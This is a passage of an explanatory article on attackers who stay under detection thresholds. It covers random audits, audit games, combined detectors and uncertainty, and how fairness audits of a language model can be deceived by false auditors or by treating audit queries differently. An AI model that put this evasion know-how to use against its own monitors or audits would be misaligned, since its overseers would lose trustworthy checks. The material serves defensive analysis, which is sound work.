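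Laws and colleagues analysed an auditor that makes four checks every 15 seconds, or 16 a minute. An attacker who accepts a 10% risk of detection can misbehave on at most about 0.7% of requests if the attack lasts a minute, and about 0.01% if it lasts an hour. In their tests, the registry handled about 85% of its normal traffic with these audits running. With the safest alternative, in which several copies of the registry have to agree on each decision, it handled about 1%.

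These limits assume that every check detects misbehavior whenever it occurs. In practice, the four checks test different things. If the registry ignores revocations but otherwise behaves correctly, only one check in four can catch it, so the attacker can misbehave about four times as often. The limits also assume that the registry treats auditors like everyone else. Laws and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use the same software as ordinary users and to copy their timing and habits. But even auditors who look exactly like ordinary users cannot detect an attacker who targets one particular user and treats everyone else correctly.

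### Committing to an audit policy

Audits can also deter people from cheating. In an audit game, the auditor announces a policy and the people subject to it respond in their own interest. In 2013, Blocki and colleagues studied audit games in which the auditor also chooses the punishment. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider many people who each claim a benefit and may lie about which category they belong to. Their example is a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets.

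A false claim is profitable if the extra payment exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose honest claims pay 1 in the lower category and 2 in the higher one, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. If the auditor checks such claims with probability q, someone in the lower category receives 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4q on average by lying, so lying is profitable when q is below 1/4. In general, the highest detection risk a claimant will accept is the extra payment divided by the penalty.

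Small changes in q near this point have large effects on the auditor's gain. In Das and colleagues' version of the example, half the claimants belong to each category and each audit costs 1. At q = 1/4, lying and honesty pay equally well, so the auditor has to allow for everyone in the lower category lying, which would make the average gain per claimant 0.25. Just above 1/4, nobody lies and the gain jumps to almost 1.875. No exact optimum exists, because raising q further only adds cost and the auditor can always do slightly better by moving closer to 1/4 without reaching it.

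If the number of audits is limited, honesty may depend on what everyone else does. Take 10,000 claimants and a capacity of 2,000 audits. If only the 5,000 people who qualify claim the higher payment, the auditor can check 40% of them, and nobody has a reason to lie. If all 10,000 claim it, the auditor can check only 20%, and lying pays. Either outcome can sustain itself. Das and colleagues assume that the worse one occurs, and they prove that no policy can rule it out unless the number of possible audits exceeds

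number of claimants × (highest payment − next highest) / penalty

In this example, that means capacity for more than 2,500 audits. The auditor won't normally use all of it, because once everyone is honest, checking slightly more than a quarter of 5,000 claims is enough, or about 1,250 audits. The remaining capacity backs up a threat to check more claims if too many people ask for the higher payment. Doubling the penalty halves both numbers.

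Responding to the pattern of claims in this way helps when audits are scarce. A fixed policy does just as well when the auditor can carry out as many audits as it is willing to pay for, as long as penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms.

Deterrence works only if the auditor can collect the penalty. An auditor can trace a benefit claimant by name and address, but someone attacking an online service through disposable accounts may lose only the price of an account, so the same rate of checking deters them much less.

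### Combining detectors that measure different things

An attacker who faces two detectors has to stay below both thresholds, so a second detector reduces the worst-case damage if it blocks attacks that the first one allows. In the residual example, the CUSUM test adds up the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs, so an attacker can add an error of 1 in the same direction to every reading. Without an attack, residuals are positive about as often as negative, and their average over 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1. Testing this average in each block of 100 readings, with a false alarm rate of 1% per block, limits the total error to about 26 per block instead of 104. This second test adds one false alarm per 10,000 readings to the 27 or so that CUSUM already produces.

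Adding detectors increases the number of false alarms. Ten independent detectors, each with an α of 1%, would together raise a false alarm in 9.6% of cases. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, the operator has to run each at about 0.1%. If the scores are Gaussian, this raises each threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations. An attacker therefore has about a third more room under each detector but has to pass all ten.

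Combining detectors helps little if they rely on nearly the same evidence. Blacklight and PIHA, for example, both look for similar queries, and combining them did little to stop one of Feng and colleagues' attacks. In Urbina and colleagues' comparison, detectors that used correlations over time and between sensors did better than those that ignored them. To evade such a detector, a false reading has to agree with earlier readings and with the other sensors.

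Further tests of a thermometer's readings cannot detect a perfect illusory attack on them, but a second thermometer that the attacker does not control could still reveal the attack.

### What uncertainty costs the attacker

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows how much risk each step carries. In practice, an attacker without a copy of the detector has to estimate this, and a wrong estimate can end the attack. Suppose the attacker will accept a 5% chance of detection overall. If each attempt has a 0.05% chance of setting off an alarm, the attacker can make 102 attempts. If the chance is 0.5%, the limit is 10. An attacker who thinks both values equally likely can make only 18 attempts while keeping the average risk below 5%, and only 10 if the limit has to hold in either case. If the true value is the lower one, the attacker gives up more than four fifths of the possible attempts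 because of this uncertainty.

Testing the live system is a poor way for an attacker to estimate the chance that an attempt raises an alarm. To be 95% confident that this chance is no higher than 0.05%, the attacker needs about 6,000 attempts without an alarm. If the chance is 0.05%, the probability of getting that far without one is only 5%. The tests would also use up the detectability budget many times over. Many operators do not tell users when an alarm sounds, so the attacker may not learn the result.

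*Risk Assessment of Stealthy Attacks on Uncertain Control Systems* (Anand, Teixeira and Ahlén, 2021) instead considers an attacker who knows a machine's parameters only within certain limits. This attacker wants a single attack that does the most damage on average while staying below the detector's threshold for every version of the machine within those limits. Because there are infinitely many versions, the calculation uses a random sample of them.

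Anand and colleagues' example is a hydroelectric generator in which one time constant may lie anywhere between 4 and 6. An attack designed for 21 sampled versions of the generator is guaranteed, with 99% confidence, to stay hidden for at least 59% of all possible versions. By their formula, raising that share to 95% would take about 315 sampled versions, and computing time had already risen from 17 seconds for 8 versions to 578 seconds for 21. The expected damage fell by about 3% as the sample grew from 8 to 21, which is consistent with each extra version further restricting the attack. They did not calculate how much damage an attacker with full knowledge could do, so the total reduction in damage due to uncertainty is unknown.

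### Secrecy and randomness

Defenders could try to preserve this uncertainty by keeping the detector secret. The usual objection is that secrets leak, and then the protection disappears all at once. Carlini and Wagner's attackers didn't need a leak, because they could train a similar protected classifier on similar data. A company that sells its detector to the public can't expect to keep it secret either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), describes how anyone with a copy of the antivirus product Cylance could work out which text it associated with harmless files and insert that text into malicious ones.

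Random choices are easier to protect, because a defender can publish the probabilities and still hide each choice. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares intruders who see where the sensors are with intruders who know only the probabilities. In its smallest example, two routes each lead to a different target, and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected attack is worth 3 to the intruder and −1 to the defender, while a detected one is worth −1 to the intruder and 1 to the defender.

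If the intruder sees the sensor, they take the other route and gain 3, while the defender loses 1. If the defender places the sensor by tossing a coin and hides the result, each route is worth 1 to the intruder on average. The intruder attacks along both and is caught on one, so their total gain falls from 3 to 2 and the defender breaks even. This happens even though the intruder knows the defender tossed a coin. If the intruder lost more than 3 when detected, instead of 1, neither route would be worth attacking.

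The limits that Laws and colleagues calculate for random audits assume that the attacker knows how often the audits take place, so they don't depend on keeping that rate secret. Secret thresholds can still make an attack harder to plan, but a defender should work out the worst-case damage from an attacker who knows the rules and treat any further benefit from secrecy as temporary. Replacing the detector regularly can renew that benefit. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining a production model every quarter so that attacks prepared against the old one lose much of their effect.

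### Deceiving a fairness audit

The organisation under audit may be the attacker. A fairness audit tests whether a system treats groups of people equally, often by measuring the difference between their rates of favourable decisions. A dishonest organisation wants this difference to look small, and its detectability budget is the risk it will accept that the auditor notices the deception.

In one such deception, which Fukuchi and colleagues called stealthily biased sampling, the organisation publishes a selection of its own decisions as evidence of fairness. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from two groups and approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, or 50% overall. It publishes 1,000 records, 500 from each group, with an approval rate of 50% in both. An auditor who compares this sample with the lender's overall approval rate and group proportions will find an exact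 match. If the auditor instead drew 1,000 records at random, the expected gap of 20 percentage points would be more than six times its standard deviation, so the auditor would almost certainly notice it.

Drawing a fair sample can be difficult when the relevant records are private and belong to many organisations. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, study auditors who each test a language model on their own confidential data and share only the number of queries and positive decisions for each group of people. Nobody can check these numbers, so an auditor who secretly works for the model's provider can invent them.

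One test used a model that labels online comments as toxic. The model flagged comments about Muslims more often than comments about Christians, with a gap of about 23 percentage points. With 20 honest auditors, two false ones were enough to move the combined result into the range that counted as fair. Each false auditor reported as many queries as the largest honest auditor, all of them comments about Muslims and none flagged as toxic.

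Discarding unusual reports is a poor defence because honest auditors' reports can also differ widely, for example when a hospital and an employer serve different people. When Biswas and colleagues made the auditors' data very different, the middle 90% of individual results spanned 181 percentage points, and many had the wrong sign. Discarding the outliers would therefore remove much of the evidence that makes the audit representative.

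Auditopus, a method from Biswas and colleagues, gives each auditor the same number of queries per round and compares each auditor's reports with that auditor's earlier ones. Honest reports stay consistent because they come from a fixed set of data. A false auditor who keeps adjusting the numbers to cancel out the honest results becomes inconsistent, and the others give those reports less weight. They report that very unfair and moderately unfair models never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were false. The method did less well on borderline models, where a small shift can change the verdict.

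A false auditor could respond by inventing one set of numbers at the start and repeating it every round. Those reports would be consistent, so the main protection would be that every auditor has the same number of queries. Suppose a model flags 30% of comments about one group and 50% about another, and each honest auditor splits its queries equally between the two. If 2 of the 22 auditors are false and report only unflagged comments about the second group, that group's measured rate would fall to about 42%. The apparent gap would shrink from 20 points to about 12, which is still a substantial error.

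The method also assumes that false auditors don't coordinate and that the provider can't distinguish audit queries from normal ones. A provider that could recognise audit queries would not need false auditors, because it could give fair answers to those queries and unfair answers to all others.

### Whether real attackers behave this way

Many of the attacks in this field exist only in research papers, and some researchers doubt that they matter much in practice. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, examines the gap between academic attacks and the incentives of real attackers. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies do not need models built to resist adversarial attacks.

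Their argument starts with cost. Making a model more robust usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose a model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and robustness reduces accuracy by z. They assume, in favour of the robust model, that attacks always succeed against the ordinary model. If an error costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, robustness pays only when

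z < p·A

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If only 1 input in 100,000 is an attack and robustness lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, the equation implies that an attack has to be about 5,600 times as harmful as an ordinary error before robustness is worthwhile.

Attackers often have easier options. Someone who can alter a medical scan inside a hospital could probably alter the written record instead, and malware authors can evade antivirus programs with ordinary tools that disguise a file's contents. Raff and colleagues examined eight attacks that others had described as practical or real. They concluded that robust models were most useful after a data theft, or where customers could take the product apart. In other cases, they thought simpler measures, such as requiring a credit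 card to open an account, could be enough. They also rated how realistic different kinds of attack were, but those ratings rest on their own judgement.

A lack of known cases is weaker evidence that stealthy attacks are rare than that conspicuous ones are. An attack that stays within a small detectability budget is unlikely to appear in a list of reported incidents, and its victim may attribute the damage to ordinary error. Some earlier judgements about which attacks are realistic also now look doubtful. Anthropic has accused three laboratories of large-scale distillation, whereas Raff and colleagues had thought it unrealistic to steal a model through its answers because building a new one would be easier. If the accusation is correct, the laboratories reduced their risk of detection by spreading their queries over many accounts, without solving any of the optimisation problems in the research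 papers.

The sceptics' strongest point is that a defender will waste money by preparing for the upper limit on undetected damage if real attackers come nowhere near it. The limit holds whether or not attackers are clever enough to reach it, but the right amount to spend depends on how common attacks are. A detector's alarm log is not enough to determine that, because it leaves out the attacks the detector missed.

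Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's predictions by hand to put an upper limit on the share that could be attacks. If 300 checks find none, an operator can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of inputs, provided the checks would recognise an attack. To show with the same confidence that attacks make up less than 1 in 100,000 inputs, the operator would need about 300,000 checks that find none.
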